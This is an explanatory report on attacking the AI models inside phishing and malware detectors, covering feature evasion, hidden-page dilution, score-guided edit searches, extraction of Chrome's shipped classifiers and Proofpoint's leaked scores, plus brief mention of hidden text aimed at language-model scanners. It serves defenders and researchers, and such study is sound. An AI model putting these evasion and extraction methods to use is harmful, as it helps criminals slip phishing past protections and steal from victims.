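# Attacks on the AI components inside security products

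## How security products use AI to judge pages, messages and files

In phishing, a criminal sends a message or puts up a web page that appears to come from a bank, an employer or a software company, and tricks the victim into handing over a password, a card number or control of a computer. Email gateways, browsers, website checkers and malware scanners try to catch such material before anyone acts on it. Early tools relied on lists of known bad addresses and on hand-written rules. Many products now also have an AI component, a trained model whose output helps determine whether to block an item, warn about it or allow it. The attacker, who has the most to gain from a wrong answer, also writes the page, message or file that the model has to judge.

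Mimecast, which sells such models, reports in *The State of Human Risk* (2026) that 55% of organisations use AI for threat detection and real-time monitoring, up from 46% a year earlier, and that 50% use it for phishing analysis and response. According to the company's press release, *42% of Organizations Report Rise in Malicious Insider Threats Over Past Year* (2026), Mimecast commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 2,500 IT and security decision-makers in nine countries in late 2025, all at organisations with more than 250 employees. The figures therefore reflect what managers at larger firms say they use, and do not show what kind of model they have or how much weight its output carries.

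### From link to verdict

*Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses payp0l.com as an example of a fake PayPal address. When an email links to such an address, an email gateway typically extracts the link and compares the address with lists of known good and known bad sites. If the address is on neither list, the product has to fetch the page and examine it.

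*Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages*, by Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, describes a classifier that Google began using in November 2008 to detect phishing pages. The system is old, but its steps still illustrate the process well. It received about five million addresses a day from Gmail's spam filters and about a thousand from user reports. It first discarded malformed addresses and any on a hand-made list of 2,778 busy, trusted sites, then recorded details of each remaining address, such as the words in it and the number of segments before the domain. Next it looked up where the site was hosted and sent the address to a headless browser, which has no window but loads a page and runs its scripts much as a visitor's browser would. The system then measured features of the loaded page, including whether it had a password field, how many of its links and images pointed to other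 domains, and which of its words were unusually prominent compared with the rest of the web.

A logistic regression then turned these measurements into a score. The model multiplied each feature's value by a weight, added the results to get a total z, and calculated the score as e^z / (1 + e^z), which lies between 0 and 1. The system marked pages that scored above 0.5 as phishing. Most went straight onto the blocklist that Firefox, Chrome and Safari consulted, but a human reviewed popular flagged pages first because a mistake would have hurt many people.

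A model can judge only the content it receives, so detection depends on the fetching step. Attackers exploit this through cloaking, which means serving harmless content to a scanner and malicious content to victims. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) encountered cloaking while collecting about 617,000 pages for *PhreshPhish*, a public dataset. Some phishing sites redirected their crawler to an unrelated page, blocked it by location or demanded a CAPTCHA. In response, the team loaded pages in full browsers, varied the browser identity and network address, and fetched pages within minutes of a report.

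Once a page has loaded, a product can pass any or all of its address, HTML source and screenshot to an AI model. For an email, it can pass on the headers, body, links and attachments, and for a program, the code and what it does when it runs.

The check can also break when a server times out, a file is encrypted, or a model returns output that the next program cannot parse. A product that then lets the item through fails open, which gives attackers a reason to make the check fail. Holding the item instead, or failing closed, delays legitimate mail. Microsoft's support page for Safe Documents describes a mix of the two. Users cannot leave the restricted viewing mode while the scan runs, but after an error or timeout they can still turn on editing, with a caution. For email, Microsoft has moved in both directions. In its 2023 *Safe Attachments policy* notice, it retired an option to treat an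 attachment as a detection when its scan failed, explaining that such failures had become much rarer. *MDO Encrypted email attachment protection* (2026) then announced an opt-in setting, due from August 2026, that quarantines messages whose password-protected attachments the scanner cannot fully analyse.

### Three kinds of model

Google's 2008 system is a feature classifier, a model that scores a page, message or file from measured properties such as its links, forms or address. Feature classifiers are fast and need little computing power, which is why security vendors still favour them for pipelines that process millions of addresses a day, according to Saha Roy and Nilizadeh in *PhishLang*. In their tests, Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, took a median of 34 seconds per page, against 0.39 seconds for the much smaller MobileBERT, and was only one percentage point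 more accurate (97% against 96%).

Small size also weakens detection, most visibly when the model has to run on the user's own machine. *PhishLang* cites a detection rate of 14% for the phishing classifier in Google's Chrome browser. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, a study of that classifier's code from 2019 to 2023, also found that it missed many known phishing pages.

A reference-based detector instead identifies the brand a page imitates and checks whether the domain belongs to that brand. Phishpedia, a well-known research system, finds the logo in a screenshot, matches it against a stored list of brands and raises an alarm if the domain is not one of the brand's own. Some detectors also require signs that the page is asking for credentials. This approach can catch payp0l.com even if the page resembles no earlier phishing page, because it looks for a PayPal logo on a domain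 that PayPal does not own. However, the list takes a lot of work to maintain, and the detector misses imitations of brands that are not on it. PhishLLM, by Liu and colleagues, therefore does without a list. It turns the logo into a text description, asks a large language model which domain the brand uses, and checks the answer against logos from an image search.

The newest kind is the language-model scanner, a security tool that gives untrusted content to a large language model and uses its answer as a verdict or as evidence. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes one that Google began shipping with Chrome 137. When a page does something typical of fake technical-support pages, such as trying to lock the keyboard, Chrome passes the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small language model on the user's device, which extracts signals such as the page's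 apparent intent. If the user has opted into enhanced protection, Chrome sends these signals to Safe Browsing, Google's central service, which combines them with other information about the site and makes the final decision on whether Chrome shows a full-page warning.

Running the model on the device partly overcomes cloaking, because the model receives the page as the user's browser received it. It also saves time, which matters because Bawa and colleagues put the average life of a malicious site at under ten minutes. They name prompt injection as a potential exploit that Google is researching. Prompt injection is text in the inspected material that a language model treats as an instruction or as trusted context.

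Real systems do not always fit one of these categories. PhishLang fine-tunes a language model on selected parts of a page's HTML but uses only the model's classification, so in practice it works much like a feature classifier. PhishLLM is a reference-based detector that relies heavily on a language model, so an attacker could target either the logo or the model's interpretation of the page's text.

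### What the attacker controls and knows

Analyses of these attacks assume that the attacker fully controls the page. In Liu and colleagues' threat model, this includes both the visible parts, such as logos and images, and the parts visitors don't see, such as scripts and hidden form fields. The attacker cannot alter the deployed detector. The model leaves out phishing pages on compromised legitimate domains. This omission matters because many detectors use a good domain as evidence that a page is legitimate.

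*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) places two constraints on an attacker who has full control of a phishing page. The attacker's changes must preserve the page's phishing function and stay inconspicuous to the victim. A fake bank login with the bank's name removed might pass every detector, but it would fool nobody. Whittaker and colleagues saw this as the defender's main advantage, because a phishing page has to look as if it belongs to a third party and ask the visitor to do something, and software can recognise both.

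The second constraint is weaker than it looks, because what a human visitor notices on a page differs from what the model reads. Koide and colleagues call this difference perceptual asymmetry. A visitor sees a logo and a login box. A model that receives the HTML also gets the comments, the metadata and any text in elements the browser never displays, and a model that receives a screenshot may pick up tiny or nearly invisible lettering. An attacker can put text for the model in those places with almost no effect on how well the page deceives the visitor.

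How much the attacker knows about the detector varies more.

- With full knowledge, the attacker has the model itself, its code and its weights. This is a realistic case for any detector that ships inside a browser or a desktop program, since the attacker can install the product too.
- With partial knowledge, the attacker understands the general method, perhaps from a published paper, but not the exact model or its threshold.
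- With access to verdicts only, the attacker submits pages or messages and observes which ones the product blocks.

Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who understands how all known detectors work and can read their implementation details. That is a sensible assumption for a designer, but it will overstate what many phishers know, because Dalton and colleagues describe ready-made phishing kits that people with little skill can buy or download for free.

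Most attacks aim to make a detector miss malicious material. The usual method is evasion, which means changing the material so that it passes the detector but still works on the victim. Whittaker and colleagues point out that victims will eventually report a page that the classifier let through, so the attacker only gains time. A short delay is enough for a site that is online for only a few minutes.

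Other attacks disrupt the check itself by making the model refuse, return output in the wrong format, or exceed its time or computing limits. These attacks may work even if the model would have flagged the content. Their success depends on whether the product fails open, meaning that it lets content through when a check fails.

An attacker can also want to cause a false alarm, so that the product blocks or accuses a harmless party. Whittaker and colleagues say that PhishTank, a community list of phishing sites, has volunteers verify submissions partly because of malicious false reports. They also expected phishers to try to pollute their training data, since more visible mistakes make a blocklist less useful to everyone who relies on it. Their system was somewhat exposed to this because it was trained on its own published blocklist, so an error could feed back into the next model. Manual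 review of user reports was partly meant to break such feedback loops.

### Rare phishing and cautious thresholds

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. Even a 1% rate makes a detector close to useless when phishing is rare. Suppose a product checks 1,000,000 pages, of which 1,000 are phishing, and the detector catches 95% of those. It correctly flags 950 phishing pages, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless pages, which is 9,990 pages.

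| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | 90% |

The last column is the detector's precision, the share of flagged pages that are phishing. If b is the share of all pages that are phishing, r the share of phishing caught and f the false positive rate, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). When b is as small as 0.001, most flagged pages are harmless unless f is tiny. Spam and user reports had already raised the share of phishing to about 1% of the pages Google's classifier scored. Even so, Whittaker and colleagues calculated that it needed a false positive rate of 0.1% to reach 90% precision.

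For most products, nobody outside the vendors knows what share of the items checked are actually malicious. Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* says that Safe Browsing assesses more than 10 billion addresses and files a day and shows more than 3 million warnings, or about three warnings for every 10,000 checks. The two counts measure different things, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how rare warnings are.

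Published accuracy figures tend to hide the problem, because researchers often test on sets in which half the pages are phishing. Dalton and colleagues, who work for the security vendor OpenText, built test sets with more realistic proportions, set each model to catch 90% of the phishing, and measured its precision. When phishing made up 24% of the pages, their best model, a fine-tuned text encoder, reached 97% precision, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was prompted but not trained for the task, reached 94%. When phishing made up 0.1% of the pages, as in the table above, precision fell to 16% and 7% respectively. The tests were harsh, since the team had removed some of the easy phishing pages and did not tune the models for the best possible result, but these choices are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

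Language-model scanners do not appear to have lower false positive rates so far. Koide and colleagues tested four models with a minimal prompt on 250 ordinary but little-visited websites and measured false positive rates between 1.6% and 6.5%. The lowest rate represents only four sites, so it is a rough estimate. If accurate, it would mean about 16,000 false alarms in the million-page example.

A vendor cannot ship a product that raises so many false alarms, because customers complain about blocked invoices and logins, and people who see many wrong warnings learn to click through the right ones. Vendors usually respond by raising the threshold, so that the product acts only on pages with very high scores. For a given model, a higher threshold removes some real detections along with the false alarms, so the table simplifies by holding the detection rate at 95% throughout. Google required better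 than 90% precision and 90% recall before releasing a new version of its classifier, which means a released version could miss nearly one phishing page in ten even before any attacker tried to fool it.

This caution makes evasion easier. Under the logistic formula, a phishing page that scores 0.97 has a weighted total of about 3.5. If the product blocks everything above 0.5, which corresponds to a total of 0, the attacker has to remove features worth about 3.5. If the threshold has been raised to 0.95 to avoid false alarms, the corresponding total is about 2.9, and the attacker only has to remove features worth a little over 0.5. The page can then reach the victim even though its score is still high.

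## Changing the features that a phishing classifier measures

By shifting the measurements that a feature classifier takes, an attacker can lower a page's score while the page looks the same and still collects passwords. A toy model, invented for illustration, shows how little this can take. It uses logistic regression, like Google's 2008 system, with three features:

z = −1 + 2a + 1.5b − 0.5n

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

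Here, a is 1 if the page's form sends its data to a foreign domain, b is 1 if a brand name appears in a domain unrelated to that brand, and n is the number of ordinary links to other pages on the same site. A larger n lowers the score because phishing pages often link heavily to the real brand's site and rarely to pages of their own. The model classifies a page as phishing if its score p is above 0.5.

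A fake bank login page with a = 1, b = 1 and no internal links has a total z of 2.5 and a score p of 0.92, so the product blocks it. The attacker then adds six internal links, which lower z to −0.5 and p to 0.38, and the page passes. The links can be invisible and lead nowhere, and the form still sends the password to the attacker. With a threshold of 0.9, one link would have been enough, since it lowers p to 0.88.

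### Where an attacker can make the change

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) sorts attacks on phishing classifiers by the point at which the attacker interferes, and calls the full range of these points the evasion-space. Suppose a detector measures the length of a page's address, and a phishing page has an address of 40 characters.

| Where the change happens | Example | Access the attacker needs |
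|---|---|---|
| The website | Publish the page at a shorter address | Control of the page, which every phisher has |
| Preprocessing | Make the measuring code report a length of 20 | Write access to the part of the detector that measures pages |
| Feature values | Give the model a length of 0 | Write access to the model's input, after the detector has checked the values for consistency |

Researchers often test classifiers by editing the feature values directly, because it is quick and many datasets contain only the values. But the edited values may describe a page that nobody could build, which security researchers call the inverse mapping problem. A single value can be impossible, such as a web address with zero characters. A combination of values can also be impossible, because features depend on one another. For example, a link-shortening service gives a page a short address, which looks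 harmless, but detectors often treat the use of such a service as suspicious. The new address also belongs to a different domain, so images and links that the detector used to count as internal now count as external. A test that changes only the address length will overstate what the attacker gains.

Apruzzese and colleagues reply that an attacker with write access to the detector avoids this problem, because the attacker does not need to build a matching page. This is correct, and an attacker could have such access on a compromised computer that runs its own detector. But someone with that much control over a victim's computer can probably steal the password without a phishing page, and the team considers such access very unlikely in phishing. The results for changes to the website therefore matter most for ordinary phishing.

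### Cheap edits made without feedback

To compare the three kinds of change, Apruzzese and colleagues trained 18 detectors, nine on each of two datasets. For each dataset, they trained three versions of a logistic regression model, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) and a convolutional neural network. One version measured 35 features of the address and domain, another measured 22 features of the HTML, and the third measured all 57. The δPhish dataset holds 5,511 harmless pages and 1,012 phishing pages, and the team drew 2,000 of each from the other dataset, known as Zenodo. They repeated everything 50 times with different random splits of the data to tell real effects from chance. On unaltered pages, the random forest with all 57 features did best, catching 97% of the phishing pages in δPhish with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 98% in Zenodo with a rate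 of 0.7%.

The team then altered 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught. The attack that needs the fewest resources assumes an attacker who cannot query the detector and knows only that such systems tend to measure address length and the balance of internal and external links. The team gave each page an address like those from a link-shortening service. For δPhish they also added 50 invisible internal links, and for Zenodo they rewrote the existing links so that the detector did not count them.

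The results varied by classifier and dataset. On δPhish, the detection rate of the logistic regression with all features fell from 86% to 36%, while those of the random forest and the neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On Zenodo, the logistic regression again did badly, the neural network got slightly worse, and the random forest showed no statistically significant change (p = 0.22). The paper's abstract reports an overall degradation of 3–10%, which understates the worst cases. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that even small losses matter because phishers put up thousands of sites a day and can make the edits in seconds with a few lines of code.

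An attacker who doesn't know how the classifier works can make phishing pages easier to detect. One random forest, trained on the address features of δPhish, caught 56% of the pages with their original addresses and about 84% with new ones, apparently because the new addresses looked more suspicious.

Changing feature values directly reduced detection far more than editing the pages themselves. When the team set most of the HTML features to their harmless values, every δPhish detector that relied on HTML alone missed every phishing page. Easy edits to the pages made the HTML-only random forest miss only about 10% of the pages it had detected before. These results suggest that phishing classifiers are much harder to evade by editing real pages than studies of edited feature values had indicated.

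### A single hidden addition

Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti got less reassuring results in *Multi-SpacePhish*, the 2024 extension of the same work, when they tried 24 further edits to a page's HTML. Eleven were invisible to the visitor, nine were hard to notice and four were obvious.

The most effective invisible edit was to add a large hidden page to the phishing page. This is a form of dilution, which means adding a lot of harmless content so that the malicious part weighs less or is never read. On δPhish, it cut the detection rate of the HTML-only random forest from 94.7% to zero. The detection rate of the version with all 57 features, the strongest detector in the original study, fell from 94.5% to 3.7%. How noticeable an edit was to a visitor had almost no relation to how much it changed the score. Obvious edits, such as changing the colour of the text, had little effect on most detectors.

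The abstract of the extended study emphasizes a different result, that changing the page and the feature values at the same time can cut the detection rate from 0.95 to 0. This combined attack is a worst case because it requires write access to the detector. The hidden page is more worrying because it achieved nearly the same result with access only to the attacker's own website.

The attack may have worked so well partly because the detectors' measuring code read the HTML as delivered, without following changes that scripts made later or checking the styling that decides whether an element is visible. A product that loads the page in a full browser and measures only what appears on the screen should be harder to evade this way, though it would be slower.

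Yuan and colleagues also tried their edits on eight detectors from MLSEC, a yearly evasion competition run by security companies. The detectors analyze only the HTML, and contestants can submit a page and receive a score. Adding fifty invisible links to ten competition pages, without tuning, lowered the average score by 3.4%. Two detectors were more sensitive, and for one page their scores dropped from 0.90 to 0.43. The hidden page lowered the average scores of two detectors from about 0.9 to 0.02 and those of two others to about 0.5. It slightly raised the scores of the other four, so a phisher who does not know which product protects the victim cannot rely on any one edit.

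### Searching for the edits that work

An attacker who can test pages against the detector can get around this uncertainty. In *Adversarial Attacks on Phishing Webpage Detectors via Heuristic Search Techniques*, Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo (2026) assume that the attacker can submit any page and read the classifier's score. Their program repeatedly edits a page and reads the new score until it falls below 0.1. The target is 0.1 rather than just under 0.5 because a product might hold borderline pages for a closer check.

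The program can choose among 16 kinds of edit, taken from an earlier attack called Raze to the Ground. Seven insert content, such as hidden links, a hidden copyright notice or a placeholder icon for the browser tab. The other nine disguise existing content. Some of these encode a script or give a suspicious link a more ordinary target. Others change the title or the external links, then use a script to restore the originals once the page has loaded.

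Lo Re and colleagues compared screenshots from before and after the edits and confirmed that the pages looked identical. But screenshots do not show whether a form still works, and one of the edits replaces a form's suspicious destination with a placeholder. The team bases its claim that the pages still function as phishing on the design of the edits.

They compared three ways of choosing edits:

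- Beam search tries the available edits, keeps the three lowest-scoring versions of the page, and repeats the process from those.
- Monte Carlo tree search simulates many sequences of edits and spends most of its effort on the branches that have lowered the score so far.
- Simulated annealing picks an edit at random and keeps it if the score falls. If the score rises from f to f′, it still keeps the edit with probability e^(−(f′ − f)/T), where the "temperature" T shrinks as the search goes on.

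The next table gives the average results against classifiers that used all 57 features. The first figure in each cell is for δPhish and the second for Zenodo. Before the attacks, the pages' average scores were between 0.86 and 0.88.

| Attack | Mean score afterwards | Edits per page | Queries per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edits from SpacePhish | 0.66 / 0.72 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 |
| Fixed batch from another study | 0.36 / 0.42 | 11 / 11 | 0 / 0 |
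| Raze to the Ground | 0.02 / 0.02 | 22 / 22 | 36 / 36 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.03 / 0.05 | 11 / 11 | 11 / 11 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.03 / 0.06 | 6 / 6 | 465 / 872 |
| Beam search | 0.02 / 0.04 | 4 / 4 | 90 / 103 |

Such figures are average scores, although the paper's abstract calls them detection rates. A separate test measured the attack success rate, defined here as the share of altered pages that a classifier labeled harmless. When the search had targeted the same type of classifier, the rate was 95–100% for logistic regression, random forests and convolutional networks, 82–100% for an ensemble of several models, and 75% for a deeper neural network. Refusals and broken outputs do not affect these rates, because a feature classifier returns a score for every page.

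Lo Re and colleagues traced a case that resembles the toy example, except that a program found the edits. Two edits raised a random forest's estimated probability that a phishing page was harmless from 0.12 to about 0.82. One replaced the page's suspicious internal anchors, and the other added hidden internal links. Before the attack, the large number of links that led nowhere was one of the strongest signs of phishing, but afterwards the same feature counted slightly in the page's favour.

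The random forests in SpacePhish had resisted blind edits fairly well, so feedback clearly helps the attacker, but it is less clear how much feedback the attacker needs. Commercial products often reveal only whether they blocked a page, and Lo Re and colleagues name their reliance on scores as a limitation. A limit on queries would also hurt some searches. With 36 queries per page against the random forest, beam search reached an average score of about 0.4, just under the threshold, and Monte Carlo tree search almost never got a page through.

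Simulated annealing needs only about 11 queries, though, and the published settings suggest that it barely uses the scores. The temperature starts at 75 and falls by 5% a step for at most 30 steps. If scores run from 0 to 1, the formula keeps even the edit that hurts the attack most at least about 94% of the time, so the program adds edits almost at random until the page passes. An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" could do much the same, so a vendor should not expect hiding its scores to stop the attack.

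Attackers may not need to query the target if they can practise on a surrogate model, which is their own copy or approximation of the detector. Lo Re and colleagues tested whether pages prepared against one classifier also evaded the others. A logistic regression using only HTML features misclassified at least 87% of the pages prepared against any other model. A deeper network using the same features misclassified at most 24%, and under 2% of those prepared against a random forest. The choice of model therefore matters a lot for an attacker working offline. It matters less when the vendor ships the classifier, as Google did in its browser and Cylance in its antivirus software.

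### Checking for unusual pages

Lo Re and colleagues also tested defences that leave the classifier unchanged and add a second check for unusual combinations of features. Four were standard anomaly detectors, which learn what ordinary data looks like and flag anything that differs too much from it. The two that raised the fewest false alarms missed about 75% of the pages from the new searches. The other two missed between a third and a half.

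The false positive rates are a bigger problem, ranging from 7% to 27% on unaltered pages. In the earlier example of a million pages, even 7% would mean about 70,000 false alarms. No vendor could block pages on that basis, though a product might use the signal to choose pages for slower examination.

A more elaborate defence measured how much each feature contributed to the classifier's score, on the theory that evasive pages produce unusual patterns of contributions. Its accuracy was 81% against Raze to the Ground and 67.5% against beam search. The published accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with a test set that was half evasive pages and a false positive rate of about 5%. If so, the defence caught roughly two thirds of the pages from Raze to the Ground and 40% of those from beam search. Searches that make fewer edits are harder for this kind of check to detect.

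### Ignoring what the attacker can add for free

A different approach is to remove the reward for adding things. A classifier is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature can never lower the phishing score. A designer can impose this on every feature that an attacker can freely increase, such as the number of internal links. In the toy model the weight on n must then be zero or positive. The simplest choice is to drop the term:

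z = −1 + 2a + 1.5b

The fake bank login page now scores 0.92 regardless of how many internal links it has. The formula guarantees this, so the vendor does not have to anticipate particular attacks.

However, it covers only additions. If the attacker hosts the password-collecting script on the same domain as the page, a becomes 0 and the score falls to 0.62. If the attacker also takes the brand name out of the domain, the score falls to 0.27 and the page passes. The first change has almost no drawback for the attacker, but the second makes the attack less effective, because payp0l.com fools more people than a random string does.

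The designer also has to choose the features carefully. Many of the features in these studies are ratios, such as the balance of internal and external links, and an attacker can shift a ratio by adding harmless links. Adding links cannot lower a count of external links. Monotonicity does not help against edits that disguise a suspicious element until the page has loaded. To catch those, the product has to measure the page after its scripts have run.

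To provide this guarantee, the model has to give up using evidence that a page is legitimate. A small online shop, for example, might have a payment form that sends card details to a payment company's domain, so that a = 1 and b = 0. If the page has ten internal links, the original toy model scores it 0.02, while the monotonic version scores it 0.73 and blocks it. The vendor could raise the threshold to 0.75, but the product would then miss every phishing page that shows only one of the two warning signs.

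Monotonic models are better known from malware scanning, where Incer and colleagues proposed them in 2018 and Microsoft has used them in its Defender antivirus product. For phishing, the SpacePhish experiments offer a rough idea of the cost, because they include detectors from which the team had removed whole groups of features:

| Random forest | δPhish: caught / false positives | Zenodo: caught / false positives |
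|---|---|---|
| All 57 features | 97% / 0.1% | 98% / 0.7% |
| HTML features only | 94% / 0.6% | 93% / 2.5% |
| Address features only | 45% / 0.3% | 98% / 0.7% |

Dropping the address features lowered the detection rate by three to five percentage points. The rise in false positives is more serious, since on δPhish it would mean about 5,000 extra false alarms per million pages. Dropping the HTML features did not reduce detection on Zenodo but lost more than half of all detections on δPhish, so a vendor would have to measure the effect on its own traffic. A monotonic classifier may well lose fewer detections, because it can keep every feature that suggests phishing and drop only those that suggest a page is legitimate and that an attacker can fake.

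### Training on evasive pages

Adversarial training keeps all the features and changes the training examples. The developer generates evasive versions of known phishing pages and trains the classifier on them, labelled as phishing, along with the ordinary data. In the toy model, training on pages with six added links would push the weight on n towards zero, say from −0.5 to −0.4. The fake bank login with six links would then score 0.52, and the product would block it, but with a seventh link it would score 0.43 and pass.

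The toy model exaggerates how easily an attacker can evade the new weights, but the weakness is general, because adversarial training trains a classifier on the attacks the developer thought of, at the strength the developer tried. The attacker can respond with more of the same edit or with a different one. Stronger training examples push the weight closer to zero, and the model then starts to misclassify shops and other harmless sites, as the monotonic version does.

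The phishing studies above do not measure how well adversarial training works. Apruzzese and colleagues list it among the defences that others should examine, and Lo Re and colleagues suggest training on the pages from their own searches. The closest test is of a separate detector of evasive pages, which Lo Re and colleagues trained partly on artificial examples from a generative model. It recognised 29% of the SpacePhish pages, 8–11% of those from the three new searches and 2% of those from Raze to the Ground. The comparison is loose because the detector was an added filter, not a retrained phishing classifier, but the results suggest that artificial examples are of little use unless they resemble the pages that attackers will build. A developer who tries adversarial training would do better to generate examples with a search like that of Lo Re and colleagues, run the search again on the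 retrained model, and count the new false alarms each time.

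## Copying a shipped detector to find its weaknesses

Finding edits that lower a page's score can take many attempts, and a vendor may notice someone submitting slightly different versions of the same fake login page. An attacker can avoid this by testing edits on a copy of the detector, called a surrogate model, and sending nothing to the real product until the page is ready.

If the detector runs on the user's computer, the attacker can read the model from the product's files or from memory while it runs. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the attacker may still be able to obtain its scores. Even when a product shows only whether it blocked something, the attacker can submit many items and record the results.

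### From answers to a working copy

An attacker who can see only the product's outputs starts by collecting harmless and malicious items like those the product judges and recording its output for each. The attacker uses these outputs as training labels, even where they are wrong, because the copy should reproduce the product's mistakes too. The attacker then guesses which features matter, trains a model on them, and checks how often it agrees with the product on new items. Where the two disagree, the attacker submits more items of that type and retrains the model.

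The toy classifier z = −1 + 2a + 1.5b − 0.5n illustrates how much a score gives away. A score p converts back into the total behind it through z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the product shows its scores rounded to two decimals, and the attacker submits four test pages:

| Test page | Score shown | Total z | Estimated weight | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 0.27 | −0.99 | −0.99 (starting value) | −1 |
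| Form sends data to a foreign domain | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Brand name in an unrelated domain | 0.62 | 0.49 | 1.48 | 1.5 |
| One internal link | 0.18 | −1.52 | −0.52 | −0.5 |

Four queries are enough to recover the whole model, despite the rounding. An attacker who sees only verdicts needs more queries but can still learn the features' relative weights. A page with both the brand name and the foreign form passes once it has five internal links, and a page with only the foreign form passes once it has two, so it takes about three links to offset the brand name. Real detectors have far more features, and an outsider has to guess what they are, so access to the product's files helps a great deal.

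Evasions found on a copy often work on the original because both models use much the same evidence. The copy does not have to be exact if the attacker leaves a margin. Suppose the copy gives each internal link a weight of −0.7 instead of the original's −0.5. A fake bank login page with a total of 2.5 before any links are added gets past the copy with four links, but the original scores it 0.62 and blocks it. If the attacker keeps adding links until the copy's score drops below 0.1, the page has seven links, and the original scores it 0.27 and lets it through.

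Some evasions also work on products that the attacker never copied. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) altered phishing pages until Google's browser classifier passed them, then tried such pages on Bitdefender's TrafficLight, a browser add-on whose workings are not public. In their best result, 81.25% of the pages got through. TrafficLight was the only other product whose verdicts the team could collect automatically. Transfer is weaker when two models rely on different evidence, which may be why the deeper network in Lo Re and colleagues' tests resisted most pages prepared against other models.

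### Google's classifier in Chrome

The best-documented case is the copying of the small phishing classifier that Google ships inside Chrome. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) describes how the researchers extracted it using only the browser and the public source code of Chromium, the project on which Chrome is built. Chrome applied the classifier, a logistic regression with 2,130 rules, to any page that its blocklists did not cover. If a page scored 0.5 or more, Chrome sent the address to Google's servers for a fuller check by a larger model. Otherwise the page loaded, so an attacker who evaded the small model also avoided the fuller check.

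Google had tried to hide the features, which included particular words and domain names, by storing only their hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a piece of text. It is impractical to reverse, but anyone can hash long lists of likely words and addresses and look for matches. Liang and colleagues used a debugger to read the weights and hashes from the browser's memory, then recovered 815 of the 1,009 features in about a day of computing. This gave them 1,807 of the rules in full (84.8%) and parts of another 196.

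They tested what they had learned about the model on 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank. Adding features that the model associated with legitimate pages was enough to get all 100 past Chrome 45, and so was removing or disguising features that it associated with phishing. When they added only features based on links and forms, pages needed an average of 2.2 and at most six. For a fake Chase Bank login, adding six terms cut the score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, lowering the weighted total from about 6.6 to about −1. Visitors can't see text in the same colour as the background, so adding terms this way has almost no downside for the attacker.

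Lei and colleagues went on to test how much of this knowledge the attacker needs. Google retrained the classifier daily, so the weights an attacker had extracted could soon be out of date. The team therefore ran one attack that used the rules and weights, one that used only the rules, and one that used only the score the classifier returned for each page. All three had an attack success rate of 100% and took less than a second per page on average. (Refusals play no part in this figure.)

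Neither Liang and colleagues nor Lei and colleagues mention a reply from Google. By 2023, Chrome had a second model, which examined a screenshot of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues extracted this model too, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*. The model was a neural network of about 3 MB that gave each page one score for being harmless and 18 scores for what appeared to be different phishing targets.

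The shipped version of Chrome's image model stored its numbers as small integers to save space and could not calculate gradients, which show how to change each pixel to lower the phishing score. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the model in a form that could calculate them. The rebuilt model and the original gave the same verdicts on 20 test pages. The team then collected 135 real phishing pages that the original had caught and used the rebuilt model to guide slight changes to their pixels. All 135 altered pages evaded the original. Preparing a page took 10.7 minutes on average on a computer without a graphics processor.

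The older classifier was still in use, and Miao and colleagues found that the 2016 method still worked on it after seven years of retraining. They needed the method for only 20 of their 135 pages, since the older classifier missed the other 115 even without changes.

That is about 15%, close to the 14% detection rate that Saha Roy and Nilizadeh cite for Google's client-side detector. The agreement may be a coincidence. Miao and colleagues chose pages that the image model already caught, which is an unusual sample. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh take their figure from an earlier evaluation, and they don't say where they cite it when it was done or which pages it covered. That evaluation may well predate the image model, so the 14% is not a reliable measure of Chrome in 2026.

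Google changed Chrome again in 2025, adding the Gemini Nano check for suspected scam pages. An attacker can still study whatever runs on the device, including the rules for when Chrome uses the language model.

Extraction may also need less skilled labour than it did in 2016. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) describes running GPT-5.5-Cyber in a loop to work out what detections, rules and models the security product Cortex contains.

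### Proofpoint's scores in returned mail

Outsiders had no copy of the model in Proofpoint's email filter, but its scores leaked through a header that Proofpoint added to the emails it processed. An outsider could obtain a score by writing to an address that did not exist at a company using the filter. If Proofpoint scored the message and passed it on, the company's mail server might return it as undeliverable with the header still attached. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) provides datasets with these scores and code for training a copycat model on them.

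It is unclear how well this worked against real filters. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says that attackers can use the scores to build a copy, then use the copy to write emails that score better, to try to deliver malicious mail. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, makes the stronger claim that the researchers bypassed the live system. Neither entry describes a test set or gives a success rate, so the case is good evidence of a leak but much weaker evidence that attacks succeeded.

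Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) acknowledged that all versions of the email product were affected but rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the leaked number was an intermediate score from a spam engine that played no part in detecting malware, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It added that most customers also used a newer engine, which changed continuously and scored mail differently for each recipient.

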